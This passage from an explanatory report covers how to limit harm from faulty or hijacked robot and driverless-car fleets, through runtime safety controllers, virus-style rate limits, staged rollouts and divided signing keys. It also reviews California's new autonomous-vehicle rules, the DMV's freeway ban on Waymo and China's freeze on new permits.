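A smaller η leaves more time but interrupts the main controller more often. Engineers also need to show that the safe controller can recover from any state in which it might take over. A cautious proof leaves out states from which the robot could recover, so the safe controller takes over needlessly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this problem with a design that works out the recoverable states for the robot's current situation and chooses between several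 safe controllers. The design remained safe under deliberately introduced faults.

The safe controller can fail if it relies on a fixed model of the robot's surroundings. A controller designed for dry ground may be unreliable after freezing rain. Cai and colleagues update the model from the latest sensor data each time the safe controller takes over. They tested this on a simulated Unitree Go2, and *Real-DRL* (2025) reports experiments with a similar design on a real four-legged robot.

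### A rover with a simulated attacker

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a small wheeled rover in the corridors of their laboratory in Pisa. They divided the rover's computer into two isolated parts. One ran the neural network and had internet access, while the other had none and contained the monitor, the safe controller and the connection to the motors.

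The monitor used a laser scanner to measure the distance to walls and obstacles. The rover had a top speed of about 3 metres per second, but as it approached a wall or obstacle, the safe controller capped its speed first at 1.5 metres per second and then at 1. If the rover came closer still, the safe controller stopped it, and a person had to confirm before the neural network could drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the safe controller triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. At 1 metre per second, the rover travels 10 centimetres in that time.

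A simulated attack through the internet connection then doubled the neural network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover began to weave, and the safe controller slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. The rover completed the course of about 20 metres without needing a safety stop or an operator to notice the attack.

This is encouraging evidence for a single robot, but the attack was mild. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that it might not count as a proper cyberattack. The attack changed only the speed, and the simulated attacker didn't try to break out of the neural network's part of the computer. A real attacker who broke out could reach the safe controller too.

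The design also has drawbacks. The safe part took up two processor cores, and the researchers had to divide the sensors and ports between the two parts, which made the system harder to build and test. They also kept the side safety zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

### What an onboard checker can miss

A checker that relies on the main software's picture of the surroundings will miss any pedestrian that the main software has missed. Hanselaar and colleagues describe designs that give the checker its own, simpler picture to reduce this risk. The rover's checker didn't use the camera, but it shared the laser scanner with the neural network, so both could have missed a glass door that the scanner failed to detect.

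The checker's separate picture will sometimes disagree with the main system's when nothing is wrong. If the checker detects an object that isn't there, it may make a car brake hard. Hanselaar and colleagues also point out that a simple backup which can only stop the car is poorly suited to motorways.

Some harm doesn't involve an unsafe speed or distance. For example, a kitchen robot could put cleaning fluid in the soup while moving slowly and touching nobody. Kim and colleagues warn that a safety measure in one part of a robot doesn't make the whole robot safe, and they find little formal proof of safety for long tasks with a lot of physical contact.

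The robots in a fleet also share the checker. In the earlier example, 100,000 hijacked robots committed 200,000 harmful acts in ten minutes. A checker that blocked 99% of harmful movements would cut that to 2,000 if it missed movements at random. But an attacker who knew which movements it missed could order every robot to make one of them, and the checker would then prevent almost none of the harm.

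### The per-robot safety floor

Nguyen and colleagues use the term "per-robot safety floor" for the protection that a humanoid keeps without any network. It includes balancing, limits on the force the robot applies to people and objects, filters that block unsafe movements, and falling in a way that reduces damage. They recommend that every function that needs the network fall back on this protection when the connection fails. In one system they cite, the robot reuses the last result from a nearby server if a new one arrives too late.

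With a safety floor, a lost connection needn't be an emergency. But a hijacker may be able to change the software that provides the floor. To prevent this, the force limits and filters would have to run on hardware that the main software and its updates can't alter, much as the rover's safe controller ran in a separate part of its computer. Fixing a mistake in that hardware would then probably require a visit to each robot.

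### Rate limits

In addition to onboard limits on what each robot can do, a rate limit can slow the spread of a problem from one robot to others. Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard Labs proposed a rate limit for computers in his 2002 paper *Throttling Viruses*. He based it on the observation that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible. A healthy computer makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently.

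Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, implemented this idea as a program. It keeps a list of the last five machines that a computer has contacted and lets connections to them through immediately. Once the list is full, connections to other machines join a queue, and the program releases them to one new machine per second. If the queue reaches 100, the program blocks all further connections, because ordinary use rarely puts more than a handful of connections in the queue.

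The throttle stopped Nimda, a real computer worm, 0.25 seconds after it began trying to spread, when it had made one connection. A version of the throttle designed for the kind of message Slammer used stopped that worm in 0.02 seconds. A slower test worm, which tried 20 connections a second, ran for 5.4 seconds and made five connections before the throttle stopped it.

The throttle worked well across a network only when most computers had it. Without it, the Nimda worm infected all 16 computers in the test network in just over 20 minutes. Installing the throttle on a quarter or half of them didn't slow the worm. With three-quarters protected, Nimda reached about half the computers in the same time, and with all of them protected, it couldn't spread at all. The throttle stops a worm from leaving a computer but not from entering, so an owner who installs it mainly protects other people. A company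 that runs a whole fleet doesn't have this problem, because it can install the throttle on every robot.

In early results from one company's network, the throttle appeared to disrupt ordinary users very little. Researchers who ran it on their own computers reported no slowdown, and it flagged none of the recorded legitimate traffic as a worm.

A similar limit could give people much more time to stop an infection that spreads between robots. In the earlier example, an infection that doubled every 10 seconds reached half of 100,000 robots in 2.8 minutes. If each robot could contact only one new robot every ten minutes, the doubling time would be at least 6.9 minutes, and the infection would need almost two hours to reach half the fleet. However, a worm that spreads slowly enough to stay under the limit would never trigger an alarm. The throttle also has to be out of the worm's reach, because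 an infection could more easily switch off a throttle inside a robot's main software. In the Hewlett-Packard tests, the throttle was in a separate operating system, and the infected copy of Windows ran inside that system.

### Limits on commands and simultaneous starts

A throttle between robots doesn't help if an intruder controls the cloud service, because the harmful commands then come from a machine the robots contact all the time. The company could limit those commands instead. Suppose a separate gateway passes on orders to at most 600 robots a minute. If people need ten minutes to respond, the intruder reaches 6,000 robots instead of 100,000. At the rate in the earlier example, those robots commit about 6,000 harmful acts before people stop them, instead of 200,000.

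The limit would also slow legitimate orders. Sending all 100,000 robots away from a flood would take nearly three hours. The company would have to exempt stop commands from the limit.

An intruder could get round a limit on how many robots receive an order at once by spending three hours sending each robot an order to act at six o'clock. The whole fleet would then start together. The company would therefore also have to limit how many robots start a new task at once. For example, a separate server could issue each robot a short-lived permit immediately before it starts, and the robot's onboard safety controller could block any start without one. However, no robot could begin new work if the server failed. Permits would also do little to prevent harm during a task that had already begun, such as a car swerving into a cyclist halfway through a trip.

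A company can also extend two-person approval from large stops to any order that starts or changes many robots. The delay matters less here than it does for stops, because starting work a few minutes late rarely hurts anyone. But the rule doesn't help if two colleagues approve every request without reading it. Nguyen and colleagues note that approvals given without enough understanding can weaken human control. They suggest recording each approval with the information the approver had at the time.

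### Dividing the fleet

If every robot accepts commands signed with the same key, stealing that key exposes the whole fleet. Suppose a company divides 100,000 robots into 20 groups of 5,000, each with its own key, and a thief has a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key. The average number of robots exposed stays the same as with a single key, at 1,000 a year. The chance that at least one group is exposed rises from 1% to about 18%, but losing all 20 keys at once becomes almost impossible.

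The company would therefore have more frequent but much smaller incidents. This is usually better, because people can respond to 5,000 hijacked robots more easily than to 100,000, and after the first incident they know to protect the other groups. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if the company stored all 20 keys in one place.

Unlike separate keys, running different software in different groups protects against a flaw in software that all the groups would otherwise share, but it makes testing harder. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026) explains that updating a fleet over time creates many combinations of software, each of which needs its own tests, and that engineers can't always test them all. BMW alone reports sending updates to more than 10 million vehicles. A robot with five components, each of which can run one of two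 versions, already has 32 possible combinations. A company that divides its testing staff among too many versions may leave more faults in each, so two or three well-tested versions could be safer than twenty.

### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, a company releases an update to a small share of the fleet first and to the rest only after a waiting period. Suppose it sends an update to 1% of 100,000 robots, waits 24 hours, extends it to 10%, waits another 24 hours and then sends it to all of them. The number of robots that have a faulty update when the fault first appears depends on how long the fault takes to show:

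| When the fault appears | Robots that have the update by then |
|---|---|
| Within two hours of installation | 1,000 |
| 30 hours after installation | 10,000 |
| On a set date after the rollout ends | 100,000 |

These figures are illustrative and assume that somebody notices the fault as soon as it appears. The rollout works well against a fault that shows early, but it doesn't protect against harmful code that an attacker has set to act later, because that code causes no trouble during the rollout. The company could run a few test robots with their clocks set forward, but that wouldn't reveal code that waits for a signal from the attacker.

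Rare faults can also get through the trial stages by chance. If a fault appears on average once in 10,000 robot-days, it probably won't appear in the first stage, and there is about a one in three chance that it won't appear in either. After the full release, it would appear about ten times a day. A fault triggered by snow won't appear at all if the first 1,000 robots are all in Phoenix in July, so the trial group should include robots from different places that do different jobs.

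Judging the trial is harder when conditions change during it. If a storm arrives on the first day, an increase in faults could come from the weather or the update. To help tell which, the company can compare the trial group with robots still running the old version in the same places. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a company retrains an AI model because conditions have changed, the same change may have corrupted the new model. The paper treats the length of the trial and the threshold for going back to the old version as things to test rather than as fixed rules of thumb.

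The main drawback of a staged rollout is delay. If the update repairs a dangerous flaw, 90,000 robots keep the flaw for two more days. Companies may be tempted to skip the stages for urgent or minor changes, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file. A safer option is to restrict what the robots may do while the repair is being tested.

A company also needs to be able to reverse an update. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a laboratory test of updates and reversals on small devices that stood in for the control units of two types of car. Reversing an update across a real fleet is harder, because the faulty software may have disabled the connection the robots need to receive the old version.

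Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots accept updates only when they are at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. This would prevent an update from cutting power to a moving robot and make it harder for a hijacker to install software remotely. Since robots charge at different times, it would also spread each update over several hours. But it would delay urgent repairs, and it would not stop a faulty update from the company itself.

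Staged rollouts have been used far more in practice than the other fleet-wide limits. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* describes them as standard practice in software engineering, but the research it reviews judged new software by measures such as user engagement, which don't show whether a machine has become dangerous. No published test appears to measure how well staged rollouts catch dangerous updates in a real robot fleet. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) adapts them to safety-critical robots by keeping each robot's digital identity the same through every update, which avoids reissuing its credentials but doesn't make faults easier to find. Nguyen and colleagues still list gradual updates that can detect harmful changes as an open problem for humanoids. The tests of onboard safety controllers used individual robots, the virus throttle's main test used 16 computers, and the start permits and separate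 keys in the examples are proposals.

### RAND's risk pyramid

Vermeer and colleagues, writing for RAND, arrange protective measures in a pyramid of three layers. The bottom layer is safe design, such as having a robot that can no longer work move to the roadside or a corner of the room and wait for collection. The middle layer is security against both hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is laws and incentives, including safety standards, manufacturer liability and outright bans. RAND has not tested this proposal on a fleet.

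Vermeer and colleagues prefer specialised robots because of a cybersecurity principle called least functionality, which means giving a system only the abilities it needs. A hijacker can't misuse an arm that a robot doesn't have. They want designers to start with as few capabilities as possible and regulators to require a reason for each addition. The principle also applies to computing power, because a robot that can't run a large AI model on board is probably less useful to an attacker who relies on one.

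They would ban armed, general-purpose robots controlled by AGI from all civilian use. They also suggest possible bans on large autonomous drones that could do great damage in a crash, and on fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. Other restrictions would depend on the setting, so a robot vacuum would be acceptable in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre.

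Some of their proposals conflict. They suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources, but they want robots to carry receivers for remote human control, for safe shutdown and for signals that keep them away from places such as oil refineries. Each receiver would help people limit harm, but it could also give an attacker another way in. A hijacked robot might ignore a keep-away signal unless a separate safety controller enforced it.

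Vermeer and colleagues raise the main economic objection themselves. The mobility, dexterity and intelligence that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it valuable to its owner. They find few, if any, restrictions that would limit risky combinations of capabilities without endangering economic competitiveness. They worry especially about American manufacturers losing ground to Chinese ones, which they consider a security risk in itself.

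Bans would also be hard to enforce. Malicious manufacturers would ignore them, and legitimate ones might follow the wording but defeat the purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check so many robots. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to begin now, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before the robots are widely used.

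## What regulators require for supervising and stopping fleets

Companies can adopt staged rollouts, onboard controllers and stop commands voluntarily, but regulators can hold them only to what the law requires. The United States has no federal law on the safety of autonomous vehicles. A bipartisan bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, was still a draft in May 2026, and earlier versions had failed (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Federal vehicle standards and recall duties still apply to driverless cars, but the states largely decide who may run a fleet and on what terms.

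California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), calls them the most comprehensive in the country. One set covers testing and the other deployment, which includes commercial robotaxi service. Some provisions took effect immediately. The deadlines for responding to emergency services apply from 1 July 2026, the date set by the state law behind them, the California Legislature's *AB1777*.

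### Who has to watch

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to continuously monitor the condition of each driverless car and its communication link, using a redundant network. Software can do this, so nobody has to watch each car. A company could therefore comply and still miss a car that is working normally but has misread a closed lane.

Police notices give the DMV a second source of information. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice to the company, which must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent because the car drove dangerously. The DMV can then ask which software version the car was running. This process is too slow to stop a car, but it could help the DMV recognise that separate incidents result from the same flaw, which no single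 officer could see.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how it assigns requests for remote assistance and how it decides how many assistants to have available. These staffing rules also apply to commercial service. They set no minimum number of assistants, though an earlier draft included ratios of remote advisers to vehicles, according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency.

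A fixed ratio would be easier to check, but it might not help much in an emergency. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars. A limit of 40 cars per assistant would have required about five more people, which would barely shorten the queue when a blackout makes hundreds of cars request help at once. A rule based on how long cars wait for an answer during a mass disturbance would address the problem more directly.

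The draft that SFMTA described also limited working hours for both remote advisers and remote drivers. The adopted text limits them only for people who remotely drive heavy lorries. Companies must assess the fatigue of all remote drivers, but the section on remote assistants has no equivalent requirement. Assistants do need a driving licence and training for each type of request they handle. An assistant who wrongly tells a car that a school bus isn't loading children can do as much harm as a tired remote driver, so the distinction is hard to justify on safety grounds.

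The permit rules barely cover fleet growth. After the San Francisco blackout, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings both argued that companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, Cyprus Mail reported. California requires a company to amend its deployment permit before making any of seven changes, such as using new types of road or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, but not before adding more cars of an approved model. The DMV can order a company to reduce its fleet later, but by then the company may have more cars than its staff can handle.

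### How quickly somebody must answer

A company must have a telephone line for emergency services whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. Remote staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets an official beside the car reach remote staff within 30 seconds.

The long wait on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout would now break the rule, but the deadline covers only the time until somebody answers. The company must have staff who can immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. There is no time limit for any of these, so a company that answered in 20 seconds would meet the deadline even if it took half an hour to clear the road.

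Letting officials move the cars also leaves them responsible for doing it. Gioino reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that public safety staff were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis.

SFMTA objected that the DMV relies on companies to certify in their permit applications that they meet the 30-second standard. It asked for monthly reports showing how many calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, and how many take longer. The adopted deployment rules require quarterly reports on immobilised cars, system failures and miles driven, but not on how quickly companies answer calls. The DMV can still ask a company about a particular incident.

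SFMTA's proposal would be an improvement, but monthly totals could hide the most important failures. Suppose a company receives 1,000 emergency calls in a month and answers all of them on time except the 31 made during an evening blackout. It would report a 96.9% success rate despite answering none of the blackout calls on time. The company would have to report answering times by hour or by incident to reveal this.

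### Orders to leave an area

Police, firefighters and emergency dispatchers can send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a place that its cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to tell its fleet. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 kilometres in that time, so it could enter the area before it receives the order.

The DMV's announcement describes a stricter duty than the adopted text does. According to the announcement, cars already inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and a company whose cars break this restriction may face limits on its permit. The two-minute deadline applies only to sending the order, so if a hundred cars receive it on time and five can't get out, the company has still met the deadline.

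The DMV's original proposal, shown beside its replacement in a draft from California DMV (2026), would have prohibited driverless vehicles from operating in the area until the public agency allowed travel to resume. Commenters objected that this went beyond the state law. The DMV agreed in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and adopted the law's wording, which requires only that the company issue a direction. SFMTA also wanted the statutory wording, because it lets emergency officials decide how long an order lasts and extend it if necessary.

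An official can send the message by any common means and identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. This makes the system easy to use but may also make messages easier to forge. The definition doesn't limit the size of the area or specify how a company should confirm that a message is genuine, and the company has only two minutes to do so. A forged order to leave a district would do less harm than a forged order to stop there, because the cars would clear the road.

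Once an emergency official gives notice that they want to use the system, a company has up to 30 business days to provide the necessary information. A city that waits until an earthquake to ask might therefore be unable to send a message in time.

The two-minute deadline applies only to vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds, or about 4.5 tonnes. The same regulations opened California's roads to heavier driverless lorries. Their operators must have staff answer an emergency line within 30 seconds, but they have no two-minute deadline for telling the lorries to avoid a fire.

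### What the car has to do

Remote assistants and remote drivers must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop "in its current travel path" and keep it there. This is useful when a car is about to hit somebody, but it can leave the car stopped in a traffic lane. For failures of the driving system, a separate provision requires the company to describe how the car will stop safely, including how it will move out of active lanes "to the extent practicable".

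That phrase allows for cars that can no longer steer. It also leaves the company to judge how far a car should drive to get off the road, for example whether it should continue 400 metres to a lay-by or stop after 50.

California requires a company to describe its backup systems and what the car can do if the link fails. The company must also certify that its cars meet current industry standards for detecting and responding to hacking and false control commands. The state doesn't prescribe a heartbeat signal or a particular response to a lost connection. Companies can therefore choose a design that suits their cars, but one could stop its cars after a few seconds without a signal while another lets them finish their trips.

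The announcement also lists access to a manual override as a requirement for dealing with emergency services, but the deployment rules require giving police and firefighters that access only if the car has an override.

The main duties correspond to the parts of the response time as follows:

| Part of the response | What California requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Continuous monitoring of the car and its connection | None |
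| Reaching a person | Remote staff answer emergency services by telephone or through the car | 30 seconds |
| Sending an order | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid an area | 2 minutes after the official's message |
| Stopping one car | Remote staff can halt it in its path | None |
| Stopping a whole fleet | The company ends the affected service when the DMV suspends its permit | None in minutes or hours |

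### No deadline or test for a fleet-wide stop

California's deployment rules set no deadline for physically halting all of a company's cars, and they don't require the company to test whether it can do so. If the DMV suspends a permit, the company must stop deploying the affected vehicles. The suspension is a legal order to the company, which still has to get a stop command to every car.

The closest thing to a required test is in the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. In it, a company must describe how it tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises. It must also give the average and maximum communication delays between cars and remote assistants, and describe how it checked that its operations can tolerate those delays.

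A tabletop exercise can show whether managers know who may order a stop, but not whether every car will receive the command. A more informative test would halt part of the fleet at a quiet hour and record how long the slowest car took to reach a safe place. Regulators could then consider how much harm a faulty car might do in that time.

The deployment rules don't require staged software rollouts either, and one provision could work against them for cars that customers own or lease. Once the manufacturer has validated and released a safety or map update, it must not let such a car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the update. This keeps owners from driving with a known flaw for months, but if validation missed a fault, the rule would also put the faulty update on every car whose owner wants it to drive itself. A manufacturer might avoid this by releasing the update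 to one group of cars at a time, provided the DMV accepts that the update isn't yet "available" to the others.

### What companies objected to

Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that commenters argued the safety case was too broad because it went further than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600. The DMV disagreed. Its statement of reasons explained that no single standard covers the safety of automated driving, so it wants each company to set out the standards and methods it used.

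The DMV made the safety case less burdensome by letting companies describe how their evidence supports their argument without submitting all of it. Some commenters worried that outside experts reviewing the documents could expose trade secrets, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect confidential information. Reviewing a description takes less work than reviewing all the evidence, but makes it harder for reviewers to notice a fleet-wide weakness that the company has missed.

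Companies also persuaded the DMV to stop collecting reports of every "disengagement", meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode. Manufacturers must instead report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. The DMV argued that the old reports included many precautionary and routine interventions and gave little useful information about safety. This criticism is reasonable, since a cautious test driver could make a good system look bad. However, if a driver takes over early because the car is heading for a closed lane, the company may not count it as a system failure, since nothing has technically failed. The new reports could then omit an early warning of the kind of flaw that later affected Waymo's fleet.

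The rules may change. Covington notes that federal law might override some of the design requirements, including the two-way voice device. That device is one of two ways to reach a person within 30 seconds. The other, a telephone line, might still be required because it isn't part of the car. The California Teamsters, a union, have promised legal action, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

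### The ban on Waymo's freeway trips

The DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before it restricts or suspends a deployment permit. It can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be completed. The company can ask for a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

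On 11 November 2026, the DMV used this power to bar Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for both testing and commercial service, citing the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones with workers and equipment present. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the agency also cited a car that tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

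Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company voluntarily paused freeway service in May, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. The DMV told CBS News that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. The ban is easier to justify given this history, which gave the DMV good reason to doubt that another fix would work without outside checks.

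Waymo responded that the construction-zone incidents on US Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as its fleet grew. A falling crash rate is compatible with the DMV's finding, because cars can become safer on most trips and still repeatedly endanger road workers in one situation.

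The ban was also fairly narrow, since Waymo could continue serving city streets, where it had more than 1,000 cars in Los Angeles alone. The DMV had a broader option, because it can immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. Waymo's November recalls covered its entire driverless fleet, so while they remain open, the DMV could in principle take every Waymo car in California off the road. Automatically suspending recalled vehicles would sometimes do more harm than good, for instance if the company had already repaired the flaw through an over-the-air update.

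The DMV's spokesman told Kelety that three cars entered the construction zone on 5 November, six days before the ban. Waymo's recall filing dates an incident involving three cars to 9 November, two days before the ban. Measured from either date, the DMV took days to act, so a permit restriction can prevent later incidents but not stop one in progress.

The ban has no end date. Waymo must first show that its cars can detect and respond properly to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Meanwhile, it continues freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

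### China's freeze on new permits

China responded to the Wuhan outage a few weeks later by suspending new permits for autonomous driving nationwide. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, reports that companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new tests or expand to more cities.

The freeze also applied to companies whose cars had not failed. The authorities had not published a cause, and if several companies shared the problem, such as a dependence on cloud services, their cars could have been vulnerable too. Stopping the growth of all fleets limited how many cars a second failure could affect, but it did not make the existing cars easier to stop or to move out of traffic.

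The draft Chinese safety standard of June 2026 would require cars to reach a safe stop without remote help. California asks a company only to describe what its cars will do if the connection fails, so the Chinese standard would be stricter on this point if the final version keeps the requirement.
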